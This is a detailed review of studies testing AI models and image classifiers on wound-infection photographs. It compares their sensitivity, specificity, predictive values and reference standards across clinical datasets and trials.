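The first stage used 155 photographs without infection labels, expanded to 620 by flipping, cropping and adding noise. For each image, GPT-5.1, a much larger model, generated written reasoning followed by an answer of "infected" or "uninfected". Training the small model to reproduce this text taught it the vocabulary of wound assessment, along with any mistakes GPT-5.1 had made.

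The second stage used only 22 labelled photographs, half of them infected, expanded to 440 in the same way. For each photograph, the model produced 16 answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final letter matched the label and 0 if it didn't. The training method compares each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 12 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes text like that which led to right answers more likely, and text like that which led to wrong answers less likely. If all 16 agree, that photograph adds nothing to the training. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version so that its reasons stay readable. The reward does not depend on those reasons, so a right letter reached by a bad argument still gets a reward of 1.

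Before training, the model classified almost every wound as infected, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 9%. The first training stage alone produced 74% sensitivity and 81% specificity, and the second alone produced 89% and 60%. Using both stages produced 86.4% and 87.1%, a better balance than either stage alone.

### Results on 56 photographs

The test photographs came from routine care at UMass Chan Medical School. The school supplied pictures of 120 wounds, 28 of them infected. The team tested the model on all 28 infected wounds and 28 randomly chosen uninfected ones.

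The infected and uninfected test photographs came from the same place, which strengthens the design because the model couldn't tell them apart by the camera or the background. The test isn't a full external validation, though, because the training data included other uninfected photographs from the school.

The team tested a range of other models on the same photographs. It did not train the general models on wounds, and asked them only whether the wound looked infected.

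| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection-Reasoner | Small multimodal, trained on wounds | 86.8% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | General multimodal | 81.8% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| SCARWID | Wound classifier | 76.8% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | General multimodal | 75.4% | 86.4% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | General multimodal | 72.1% | 86.4% | 57.9% |
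| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General multimodal | 69.6% | 59.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | General multimodal | 67.1% | 85.7% | 48.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Image classifier | 62.5% | 46.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | General multimodal | 61.1% | 96.4% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | General multimodal | 56.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| MedGemma 4B (Google) | Medical multimodal | 50.0% | 92.9% | 7.1% |

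EfficientNet-B0 and Llama 3.2 have almost the same accuracy, but EfficientNet-B0 missed 15 of the 28 infected wounds and raised 6 false alarms, while Llama missed one and raised about 21. With equal numbers of infected and uninfected wounds, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a missed infection and a false alarm lower it by the same amount. But for patients, relying on EfficientNet-B0 would mean going home with untreated infections, while relying on Llama would fill the clinic with people who could have waited.

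Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also err in opposite directions. Claude flagged every infected wound but cleared only 13% of the uninfected ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged only 59% of the infected wounds but cleared 80% of the uninfected ones. Claude's perfect sensitivity isn't much of an achievement, because a tool that flagged every wound would also have it.

These figures reflect each model's threshold for answering yes to this particular question, not how well it could rank wounds by risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might do much better with a different prompt, or if asked for a score to which a hospital could apply its own threshold. The test collected only yes-or-no answers, so it can't show whether it would.

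### What 28 infected wounds can establish

Infection-Reasoner's 86.4% is an average over five runs. The published figures fit four runs that caught 24 of the 28 infected wounds and one that caught 25. Running the model again on the same wounds shows how steady it is, but it adds no new patients, so the uncertainty depends on the 28. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for a share p of n cases is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

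The model detected 24 of 28 infections, a sensitivity of 86% (95% confidence interval 69% to 94%). Its true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about one infection in 17 to nearly one in three. The interval for specificity is about as wide.

This also weakens the ranking of the models. Busaranuvong and colleagues report that Infection-Reasoner was significantly more accurate than every proprietary model except GPT-5.1. They name a two-proportion z-test, but applying it to 56 photographs gives p values of about 0.12 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.05 against Gemini 3 Flash, not the published 0.03 and 0.02. The advantage over GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 remains significant.

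Accuracy also varied with wound type, from 94% for pressure injuries to 81% for venous ulcers. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on diabetic foot ulcers (93% against 89%). Each group includes only a fraction of the 56 patients, so the order could easily change with a larger sample.

### Predictive values at the clinic's infection rate

Half of the test wounds showed infection, compared with 28 (23%) of the original 120. The table applies each model's sensitivity and specificity to all 120 wounds.

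| Model | Infected wounds missed (of 28) | Uninfected wounds flagged (of 92) | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 67% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 15 | 60% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 33 | 42% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 18 | 47% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 80 | 26% | 100% |

On the balanced test set, Infection-Reasoner's positive and negative predictive values were both about 87%. At the clinic's infection rate, one flag in three is a false alarm, and about one all-clear in 22 is wrong. If the true sensitivity is 69%, the bottom of the interval, the model misses nine infections instead of four, and one all-clear in ten is wrong.

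When GPT-5.2 judged a wound uninfected, it was right 87% of the time. Because 77% of the wounds were uninfected to begin with, this judgment lowers the chance of infection only from 23% to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100% of the time, but it judged only three or four wounds uninfected per run, so that figure is very weak evidence.

A clinic's infection rate also gives little information about the kinds of infection it sees. Busaranuvong and colleagues note that many patients with severe infections go to emergency services first. A home-care service would see a different mix of infections, so the model could perform better or worse there even if the infection rate were the same.

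### The expert and the written reasons

A physician with more than 30 years of wound experience rated Infection-Reasoner's written explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The physician rated explanations for only 34 of the 56 wounds, those where he or she agreed with the reference label.

| Reference label | Rated | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
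| Infected | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 34 | 21 | 11 | 2 |

The model explained its answers well when a wound was not infected but poorly when it was. For infected wounds, it relied on slough, dead tissue and general redness, which the physician considered too nonspecific to establish infection. It also confused the redness of infection with that of poor blood supply, Stage 1 pressure injury and moisture damage, and it sometimes failed to mention exposed bone. Such confusions lead to wrong treatment, and the model made them while explaining answers that the accuracy figure counts as correct.

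In one dangerous case of under-triage, the model described an infected toe as having only mild redness, with no obvious spreading infection or abscess, and called it uninfected. The physician thought the bone might be involved and pointed to a boundary marked on the skin, which suggested that somebody was already tracking the infection's spread. The physician also noted that a single photograph can't rule out an abscess. A nurse without wound training would probably have found the model's explanation reassuring.

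The team also asked four multimodal models whether the signs named in each explanation were visible in the picture. Average agreement ranged from 72% to 90%, depending on the judge. An explanation can pass this check even if the signs it names don't justify the answer. One of the judges, GPT-5.1, was also the source of the model's vocabulary.

The table omits the 22 wounds on which the physician disagreed with the reference label, and these matter more than anything it includes. The physician agreed with the label for 20 of the 28 uninfected wounds but only 14 of the 28 infected ones. If the physician gave the opposite answer in every disagreement, agreement was 61% and kappa was 0.21, close to the result for remote readers in Brisbane. Infection-Reasoner matched the same labels 87% of the time.

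The interpretation of this result depends on how the clinic labelled the wounds. If clinicians had examined the patients, the physician may have disagreed with the labels because the photographs don't show the deciding signs. It would then be surprising that a model trained on 22 labelled pictures did so well without those signs. If the labels were based mostly on appearance, experienced people often disagree about the same wound, and a high score for the model shows that its answers match one person's judgement. In either case, a second and third expert should have rated all 56.

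### SCARWID against clinicians

The same problem affects *Comparison Of A Novel Deep Learning Model With Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a conference abstract in which Chaudhry, Busaranuvong and colleagues compared SCARWID with 16 medical students and doctors on 1,208 foot ulcer images with expert labels. The readers divided the images among themselves, so some groups may have had harder images than others.

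| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARWID | 85% | 78% | 81% |
| Medical students (4) | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Plastic surgery residents (5) | 35% | 89% | 63% |
| Emergency physicians (3) | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Plastic surgeons (4) | 48% | 80% | 65% |
| All clinicians | 52% | 74% | 64% |

SCARWID outperformed three of the four groups by more than chance would easily explain. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that it also outperformed the fourth group, the students, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28 percentage points worse than SCARWID to 2 points better, so that difference could be chance.

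The residents were clearly more reluctant than SCARWID to call a wound infected, but a different threshold can't account for the whole gap between SCARWID and the clinicians. SCARWID flagged 85% of the wounds labelled infected and 22% of those labelled uninfected, a difference of 63 percentage points. The difference was 26 points for the clinicians together and 14 points for the emergency physicians. Changing the threshold wouldn't normally raise differences this small to 63 points.

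SCARWID separated the labels better than the clinicians did, but this does not show that it was better at separating infected patients from uninfected ones. Its figures are the same as in its original test, where the labels were the two Lancashire consultants' judgements of how the wounds looked. SCARWID had trained on thousands of those judgements, whereas the clinicians had presumably seen none and had to guess how the consultants would label each image.

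A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 600 of 1,000 ulcers are truly infected. Labellers working from photographs call 70% of the infected ulcers and 20% of the uninfected ones infected, which makes 500 "infected" labels. An equally skilled clinician judges the same photographs independently. A model matches 85% of the "infected" labels and 78% of the "uninfected" ones, as SCARWID did, and its errors don't depend on whether the ulcer is truly infected.

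| | Matches the label | Right about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 62% | 74% |
| Model | 82% | 66% |

The study would report that the model clearly outperformed the clinician, with figures close to the published ones, even though the clinician was the better diagnostician. There is no evidence that the real labels were this poor. The model may instead have been the better diagnostician, because a model can average out its labellers' errors. The published comparison is consistent with both possibilities.

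Medical students matched the labels slightly better than plastic surgeons did, which is a little suspicious. With four people in each group this may be chance, but experience should help more if the labels tracked infection closely. For now, the result is good evidence that SCARWID has learned how two consultants judge photographs. Showing that it diagnoses better than clinicians would require scoring both against an examination of the patient that neither had seen.

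### Higher scores in Chengdu and Ohio

Two other studies from 2026 report scores above 90%, partly because of how the teams chose and labelled the photographs. *Scalable and objective wound infection screening from clinical images using deep learning* (Wang, 2026) used 4,000 photographs from one hospital in Chengdu, China, half of them of infected wounds. They show burns, injuries, surgical cuts and the main chronic wounds. Three senior specialists independently labelled every picture by the International Wound Infection Institute's criteria, with high initial agreement (kappa 0.84), then discussed each disagreement until they all agreed. The photographs may have shown clearer cases than those in other studies.

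The best network correctly classified 90% of 400 test photographs from patients who were not in the training set, with an AUC of 0.95. The paper gives two versions of its errors. In one, the network missed 23 of 200 infected wounds and raised 16 false alarms, and the other swaps these two figures. Accuracy is the same in both, so readers can't tell whether sensitivity, the most important measure for a triage tool, was 88.5% or 92%.

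Four non-specialist doctors judged the same 400 photographs. Their accuracies ranged from 73% to 82%, and their sensitivities were 59%, 77%, 87% and 94%. The doctor with 94% sensitivity missed 12 infections, fewer than either version of the network, but raised 59 false alarms. Wang also says the network recognises infection earlier, but the study used single photographs and did not measure timing.

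If 10% of wounds in a general clinic were infected, roughly half of the wounds this network flagged would be uninfected, whichever version of its errors is right. The doctors would also have more false alarms at that rate.

Wang, Fridberg and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators*, classified images of the skin around external fixator pins, which often becomes infected. An external fixator is a frame outside the limb that holds broken bone in place with metal pins through the skin. The team cropped 666 pin sites from photographs taken at a children's hospital in Ohio, and 201 of them looked inflamed or infected. The team's network reached an AUC of 0.975, with a sensitivity of 93% and a positive predictive value of 92.5%.

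Two clinicians scored the pin sites from the pictures alone, and the team discarded any picture where they disagreed about infection. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test much easier, because a network would probably also get those pictures wrong, and a tool in use can't skip them. The team also treated different pin sites on one patient as separate pictures, so the same leg may have been in both the training and test data.

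In the pin-site study, infected sites were the minority, and an earlier version of the network, trained with an ordinary penalty for errors, detected 79% of them. When the team changed the penalty to give more weight to hard examples, the network detected 90%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 95% to 89%. Developers therefore partly determine the balance between missed infections and false alarms during training, before anyone sets a threshold.

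### Surgical wounds from social media

Xu, Tsilimigras and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing triage in *SurgWound-Bench*. They collected nearly 700 pictures of surgical wounds from sites such as Instagram and Reddit. Surgeons rated each one for infection risk (low, medium or high) and urgency (home care, a clinic visit or emergency care). If three multimodal models had all called a picture low-risk, only one surgeon rated it, so only that surgeon could catch an infection the models had missed. Otherwise two surgeons rated it, and a third settled disagreements.

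The team's own system, WoundQwen, first predicts signs such as redness, swelling and discharge, then uses them to judge the risk and urgency. It got the infection risk right for 83.2% of the test pictures, ahead of every general model in the comparison. But the published figures imply that 114 of the 137 test pictures were low-risk, so a program that rated every picture low-risk would also have scored 83.2%.

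WoundQwen is still more useful than that program, although accuracy does not show the difference. Its figures imply that it called only 5 of the 23 medium- or high-risk wounds low-risk and gave false warnings for 14 of the 114 low-risk ones.

WoundQwen did badly on urgency. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% for always answering "home care". The surgeons thought that 18 of the wounds needed a clinic visit or emergency care, and WoundQwen assigned 11 of them to home care. It recognised neither of the two emergencies as an emergency. Two cases are too few to show how it handles emergencies in general, but 11 of 18 is a lot of under-triage for a system whose infection-risk answers looked sound. A separate model produced the urgency answers, so good results on infection risk don't guarantee good results on urgency.

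When Xu and colleagues also gave two general models the surgeons' notes on redness, swelling and the other signs, accuracy on infection risk rose from 41% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 54% to 77% for Claude 3.5. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in detecting the signs in the images. Both models are now old, and their successors may detect these signs better.

### Newer multimodal models

Published tests lag well behind model releases. *Variability in Nurses' Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models*, by González-García, Villacorta Dos Reis and colleagues, is the newest comparison, published in October 2026. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have successors. The team photographed 30 wounds in León, Spain, with a recent iPhone, and 18 nurses with wound training answered seven questions about each picture. Each model answered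 the same questions once.

When asked about signs of infection, an average of 52% of the nurses chose the most common answer for each wound. The models gave that answer for 7 to 14 of the 30 wounds, and all three models agreed on only five. The question had more than two possible answers, so some of these mismatches may be between neighbouring answers, such as suspected and clear infection. Across all seven questions, Gemini gave the most common answer as often as the nurse who gave it most, while GPT-5 and Claude gave it less often than any nurse.

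González-García and colleagues had no examination or test result to score answers against, so they report agreement, not accuracy. A model that disagreed with most of the nurses may have been right. The study does show that changing the model often changes the answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use one on patients.

*AI vs. MD*, a December 2025 comparison, reports more favourable results. ChatGPT and Gemini described 20 hard-to-heal wounds and suggested treatment, and their answers did not differ significantly overall from the reference answers. According to the paper's discussion, 20 cases are too few to show equivalence. Both models recognised a leg with critical ischaemia and advised urgent vascular assessment. They also recommended compression for venous ulcers, which was right in those cases but is risky unless the blood supply has been checked.

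Some researchers are turning to models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests eleven such models on a laptop, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with and without labelled example pictures in the prompt. The models choose one label for each wound image, so the paper does not address how urgently a patient needs care.

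Newer general models may well read wounds better than any in these tests, but the UMass results are a reason not to assume so. GPT-5.1 missed about six of the 28 infected wounds, and the later GPT-5.2 missed about 11. With so few wounds, part of that difference may be chance. Still, a clinic that had tested its tool with GPT-5.1 and then accepted a routine update to GPT-5.2 could have nearly doubled its missed infections.

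## Tests on photographs sent in by surgical patients

Some hospitals now ask patients to photograph their surgical wounds at home, and staff have to review every picture. Rochon, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds*, mention a heart surgery hospital that receives 300 pictures a week, and a study in which nearly one patient in ten waited more than 24 hours for a review. Three teams have built software to sort these pictures, each using thousands of photographs from routine care or follow-up. One team compared its software's results with nurses' readings of the same photographs, another with infections that clinicians confirmed within 48 hours, and the third with a surgical registry.

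### The Isla model

Isla Care, a British company, runs a platform for uploading wound pictures. Rochon and colleagues used 41,608 photographs from its library, 87% of them taken by patients, after clinicians had removed those whose quality was too poor to support a decision. They set aside one random picture from each of 3,634 patients for testing and trained the model on the other 37,974. They report excluding the test patients' other pictures from training, but the training and test sets add up to all 41,608 photographs, which is consistent with that exclusion only if the library total already omits those pictures.

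The software first locates the wound in the picture. Separate models then look for four features: discolouration, unexpected fluid or tissue, a gap in the incision, and stitches or clips. The software discards low-confidence findings and anything outside the main wound area. If at least one feature remains, it flags the picture as "priority". The operating point therefore depends on several cut-offs.

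Two specialist nurses read each test picture independently, and a third settled disagreements. The nurses marked 1,136 pictures as priority, and the model flagged 1,014 of these, a sensitivity of 89%. It also flagged 1,073 of the 2,498 pictures that the nurses considered routine, a specificity of 57%. In total, it flagged 57% of the pictures. Clinicians on this platform still look at every picture, so the 122 priority pictures that the model missed would still be reviewed, but later.

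Stitches and clips probably account for much of the 89% sensitivity. The nurses saw them in 848 of the 1,136 priority pictures, so only 288 were a priority purely for another reason. The model caught between 58% and 100% of those 288, depending on how many of its 122 misses were among them. Stitches are normal in a recent wound, and the team plans to count them only when more than 14 days have passed since the operation. The model was worse at finding features that suggest trouble, with a sensitivity of 62% for discolouration, 63% for a gap in the incision and 73% for unexpected fluid or tissue. There were some differences by skin tone.

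Nobody checked whether any of these patients had an infection, so the number of infections the model missed is unknown. The nurses had trained with the same written definitions and practice images as the medical students who labelled the training pictures, so the 89% measures how well the model learned to apply those definitions. The test was not an external validation, because every picture came from the same library. A 2026 randomised feasibility trial, *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery*, has since tested the model with patients.

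### Confirmed infection within 48 hours

*Multimodal machine learning to predict surgical site infection* (McLean, Sgrò and colleagues, 2025) draws on two studies of patients recovering from gastrointestinal surgery in NHS Lothian, the health board that covers Edinburgh. For 30 days after their operations, patients could answer simple questions about symptoms and send photographs. A quarter of the 423 patients never sent anything. The rest sent 1,545 responses, of which 57 (3.7%) came within 48 hours of a confirmed infection. The researchers confirmed infections from phone calls, medical records and logs of wound checks in the community.

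One network estimates the risk of infection from the patient's answers, and another estimates it from the photograph, which the software shrinks to 256 by 256 pixels. The system combines the two estimates into a single probability. It uses the symptoms alone if the patient sent no photograph, and the highest risk if the patient sent several. It treats an unanswered question as "no symptom", so it is more likely to under-triage patients who skip questions.

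The combined model had an AUC of 0.762, compared with 0.777 for the clinicians who had triaged the same patients remotely. This comparison probably favours the model, because a clinician who answers only yes or no has a single operating point, so the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

Counts at a fixed threshold are more informative. McLean and colleagues simulated two ways of using the model with a threshold of 20%. In the hybrid version, the model clears every response with a predicted risk of 20% or less, and clinicians read only the rest. In the fully automated version, the model's output alone determines who needs an examination. The last row of the table shows a third option, calculated from their figures, in which patients flagged by the model go straight to an appointment and clinicians read every response it cleared.

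| Who decides | Infected responses missed (of 57) | Uninfected responses sent for examination (of 1,488) | Responses clinicians read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 18 | 158 | 1,545 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 84 | 272 |
| Model alone | 17 | 232 | 0 |
| Either the model or a clinician | 9 | 306 | 1,273 |

At two minutes per response, the hybrid would cut reading time from 51.5 hours to 9.1, a reduction of just over 80%. (One table in the paper gives the starting figure as 25.8 hours, but 1,545 responses at two minutes each take 51.5.)

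McLean and colleagues conclude that the hybrid saves time without compromising accuracy, but sensitivity fell from 68% with clinicians alone to 54% with the hybrid. The hybrid flags a patient only if both the model and a clinician do, so it can't catch any infection that clinicians alone would miss, and it missed eight that they had caught. The share of cleared responses that came from patients with an infection rose only from 1.3% to 1.8%, but it would have been just 3.7% even if every response had been cleared unread.

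The last row is calculated from the same overlap. Clinicians caught 39 infected responses, the model caught 40, and both caught 31, so at least one of them caught 39 + 40 − 31 = 48. This version halves the number of missed infections but nearly doubles the number of examinations, from 197 to 354, and saves little reading time. The model and the clinicians evidently miss different infections, so a hospital can combine them either to save time or to catch more infections.

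The 20% threshold is also high for a tool that clears patients without human review. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the tool would clear a patient with a 19% chance of infection.

These counts probably overstate how well the model would do with new patients, because the simulation included the responses used to train it. But the reference standard favoured the clinicians. During the original studies, they had told patients with suspicious responses to get examined, so an infection they suspected was more likely to be diagnosed within 48 hours. One they overlooked might have been diagnosed later and counted as no infection. If the model flagged it, the flag would then have counted as a false alarm. The counts are also of responses rather than patients, so an infection missed in Monday's response might have been flagged in Tuesday's.

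### What symptoms add to a photograph

McLean and colleagues trained their networks on the more recent study (2021–22) and tested them again on the older one (2016–20). They call this an external validation, but both studies came from the same health board, so the test gives little evidence of how the networks would perform elsewhere. The table gives the AUC for confirmed infection within 48 hours.

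| Input | Reader | Recent study | Older study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Network | 0.811 | 0.854 |
| Symptoms | Clinicians | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| Photographs | Network | 0.841 | 0.671 |
| Photographs | Clinicians | 0.639 | 0.784 |
| Both | Network | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Both | Clinicians | 0.777 | 0.918 |

The model and the clinicians scored nearly the same in the recent study, but in the older one the clinicians scored higher, 0.918 to 0.834. That difference is uncertain because only eight of the older study's 490 photographs were taken within the 48 hours around a diagnosis. For photographs alone, the network's 95% confidence interval was 0.437 to 0.904, so it may have done no better than guessing.

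In the older study, the network's AUC was 0.671 with photographs alone, 0.854 with symptoms alone and 0.834 with both, so adding photographs to symptoms did not help. In the recent study, the network that combined symptoms and photographs did worse than the networks that used either alone. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical formula, did as well as the network when both used only the symptoms, with AUCs of 0.830 and 0.848.

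The photographs may have added so little because patients can see redness and discharge themselves and know whether they are new. These were the only two reported symptoms that predicted infection independently of the others. However, some patients reported no symptoms shortly before their diagnosis, so a tool that relied only on questions would miss these patients.

In both studies the clinicians, unlike the network, did better with the photographs and the patients' answers together than with either alone. This agrees with the trial that Macefield and colleagues cite, in which adding images made a symptom-based assessment more specific. The photographs probably contain useful extra information that the network failed to combine with the answers, which isn't surprising given how few infections it had to learn from.

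Earlier studies don't establish how much asking about symptoms improves on photographs alone. Tabja Bortesi, Ranisau and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for the Image-Based Identification of Surgical Wound Infections*, reviewed ten studies published up to 2022. None included an external validation, and the reviewers judged nine to be at high risk of bias. Two of the ten used data from the same 572 women in Rwanda, whom a doctor examined about ten days after a caesarean section. One developed models from questionnaire answers and images, and its best model had a median AUC of 1.0. The other used only the images and reached 0.655. A perfect score from 62 infections is hard to believe, so the gap probably exaggerates the value of the questions. The image-only result deserves more attention because the women were photographed and examined on the same day.

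### The Mayo Clinic system

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, lets patients send pictures through an online portal. For *Imaging Based Surgical Site Infection Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, Muaddi, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,900 pictures that 6,060 patients had sent within 30 days of surgery at nine hospitals. They identified infections from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), a registry of complications after surgery, which listed a superficial or deep wound infection for 386 patients, about 6%. Two surgeons reviewed the pictures, but only to mark which ones showed a surgical wound.

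The first network checks whether a picture shows an incision, because patients also send other pictures through the portal. A second network then looks for infection in the pictures that pass. According to Mayo Clinic, the system was 94% accurate at finding incisions and had an AUC of 0.81 for infection. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery* (Bis, Gościńska-Bis and colleagues, 2026) gives the system's published sensitivity for infection as 53%, which means the system missed nearly half of the positive cases. Muaddi and colleagues had reported 60% in an earlier conference abstract.

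The incision check can cause more infections to be missed. According to the paper's abstract, it recognised 94% of the wound pictures, so about one in 17 would not reach the infection network.

The infection network also had an accuracy of 78% and an F1 of 73%, according to the abstract. Together with the sensitivity of 60%, these figures imply that about half of the test pictures were from infected patients and that the specificity was about 96%. Infection is much rarer among real portal pictures, and when the team ran both steps on the natural mix of pictures, 43% of the flags were correct.

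As a rough guide to what a lower threshold would cost, suppose that the scores of infected and uninfected wounds follow two bell curves of equal width. The specificity at any chosen sensitivity is then

specificity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With an AUC of 0.81, a sensitivity of 90% would reduce specificity to about 48%. If 6% of pictures showed infection, roughly one flag in ten would be correct. The system could still put pictures in a useful order for review, but a hospital that used it to clear patients would have to accept either many missed infections or a great many false alarms.

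Muaddi and colleagues tested the system by cross-validation, repeatedly training a network on most of the data and testing it on the rest. They did not test it on an outside hospital. The infection rate comes from patients who chose to send a picture, and it would probably be lower in a programme that asks everyone for regular photographs. In August 2025, Mayo Clinic's *AI-powered imaging tool enhances detection of surgical site infections* announced a larger validation on more than 100,000 images and said that prospective studies were under way.

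### Photographs taken before the infection shows

A registry outcome can be a fairer test than a reader's label. If the software detects an infection from faint redness that nurses overlooked, the detection counts as a false alarm against the nurses' labels but as correct against the registry. The registry also includes infections that clinicians found by touch, from a fever or from a laboratory test. Mayo Clinic hopes that software will eventually detect infection before staff can see it, which only a test against later outcomes could show.

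However, the registry records which patients had an infection, not which photographs show one. Suppose a patient sends pictures on days 3, 6 and 9 after surgery, redness appears on day 8, and a doctor diagnoses an infection on day 11 (about the average time to diagnosis in the recent Edinburgh study). If all three pictures are given the registry's label, they count as "infected", although the first two show a normal wound. A perfect reader would flag only the third and score a sensitivity of 33%.

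The abstract by Muaddi and colleagues describes no time limit between photograph and diagnosis, so this may have lowered their results. If v is the share of "infected" pictures in which the infection is visible, s is the sensitivity for those pictures, and f is the share of normal-looking wounds that the model flags, then

measured sensitivity = v × s + (1 − v) × f

If f, the share of photographs without visible infection that the model flags, is 4%, a measured sensitivity of 60% could mean that every infection was visible and the model caught 60% of them, or that only 70% were visible and it caught 84% of those. These two models would differ greatly in their value to a nurse, but they can't be distinguished using the registry data. Photographs taken after successful treatment create a similar problem, because the wound may look healthy again but still be labelled "infected".

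McLean and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a response as infected only if the diagnosis came within 48 hours. In the example, only the picture from day 9 would count. But if the patient couldn't see a doctor until day 13, even that picture would count as uninfected, and a correct flag would be recorded as a false alarm. In the Edinburgh studies, only 24% of the responses that clinicians rated as high-risk from the symptoms were followed by a confirmed infection within 48 hours. Some of the others may have been real infections that were diagnosed later.

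Registries can also miss infections. Yi, Tang and Jung (2026), in *Are superficial surgical site infections underrecognized in Black patients?*, compared matched Black and White patients in NSQIP, the registry used for the Mayo Clinic labels. After open abdominal surgery, the registry listed superficial infections for 2.54% of Black patients and 3.60% of White patients, but the rates of deeper infection did not differ significantly. Clinicians may have overlooked redness on darker skin, although the data can't prove it. If they did, a correct software alert for one of these missed infections would count as a false alarm.

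### The three results side by side

Sensitivity is lower in the studies whose reference standard depends less on the photograph. But the systems also differ in how readily they flag a wound, so the table also gives the share of negative cases that each system flagged. The Edinburgh row is for the model alone, and the Mayo Clinic row uses figures from the abstract.

| System | What counts as positive | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Difference |
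|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isla | Nurses saw one of four features in the picture | 89.3% | 43.0% | 46.3 points |
| Edinburgh | Confirmed infection within 48 hours | 70.2% | 15.6% | 54.6 points |
| Mayo Clinic | Infection in the registry | 60% | About 4% | About 56 points |

Isla has the highest sensitivity but the smallest difference, even though its reference standard was the easiest to match. Much of its lead in sensitivity comes from flagging more wounds of every kind. The difference varies with the threshold, and the three systems looked for different things, so the table doesn't show which is best.

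The Edinburgh data isolate the effect of the reference standard better, because the patients and the method stayed the same. McLean and colleagues trained a network on patients' symptoms, and its AUC was 0.988 for predicting whether clinicians would suspect an infection but 0.811 for predicting confirmed infection. The clinicians had based their suspicion on the same answers that the network received, so their suspicion was easy to predict. With photographs alone, the two AUCs were similar (0.817 for suspicion and 0.841 for confirmed infection), perhaps because clinicians' impressions of pictures are harder to predict.

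A wound's appearance can also be a poor guide to whether it needs treatment. Bis and colleagues collected 735 photographs of 88 wounds after heart surgery in Katowice, Poland. Two surgeons agreed closely on which photographs showed inflammation (kappa 0.89), and 28 of the wounds looked inflamed in at least one. Only four patients had a confirmed complication, which the team defined as a positive culture plus treatment with antibiotics and surgical removal of dead tissue. Software that matched the surgeons perfectly would therefore have flagged seven wounds for every confirmed complication.

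The team's own classifier flagged five of the six inflamed wounds in its test set and missed all four pictures of the sixth. The test set included only one of the four confirmed complications, which the classifier flagged. Bis and colleagues say their most tentative claim is that the classifier can find wounds that need treatment. They consider their claim that it reproduces surgeons' visual judgement better established, and the Isla test also measured this.

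## Trials and pilots in clinical use

Accuracy on stored photographs doesn't show what staff and patients do with a tool's answer. Teams in the UK, Spain, Germany and South Korea have tried image-reading software on wounds during patient care. Only the UK team randomised patients, and its trial was too small to show whether the software helps them. A larger randomised trial without such software gives some idea of how much of any benefit comes from asking patients for photographs.

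### The WISDOM trial

*AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery* reports WISDOM, a feasibility trial of the Isla model in patients recovering from coronary bypass surgery in London and Newcastle. Its main purpose was to find out whether a bigger trial would be practical. Of the 120 patients, 62 had usual follow-up plus Isla and 58 had usual follow-up alone. Patients in the Isla group were asked to send wound photographs and fill in a questionnaire 7, 14 and 21 days after surgery.

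In the protocol *Digital wound monitoring with artificial intelligence to prioritise surgical wounds* (Tanner, Rochon and colleagues, 2024), the software flagged photographs for priority review, but clinicians looked at every photograph. Stitches and clips now counted as a warning sign only if they were still there more than 14 days after surgery.

The software and the clinicians assessed the same 349 photographs. The software flagged 154 of them, including 39 that the clinicians thought did not need flagging, and missed five that the clinicians wanted to prioritise.

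| | Clinicians: priority | Clinicians: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 115 | 39 | 154 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 190 | 195 |
| Total | 120 | 229 | 349 |

Sensitivity was 95.8% (115 of 120) and specificity was 83.0% (190 of 229). About three in four flags were correct (115 of 154), as were 97% of the all-clears (190 of 195).

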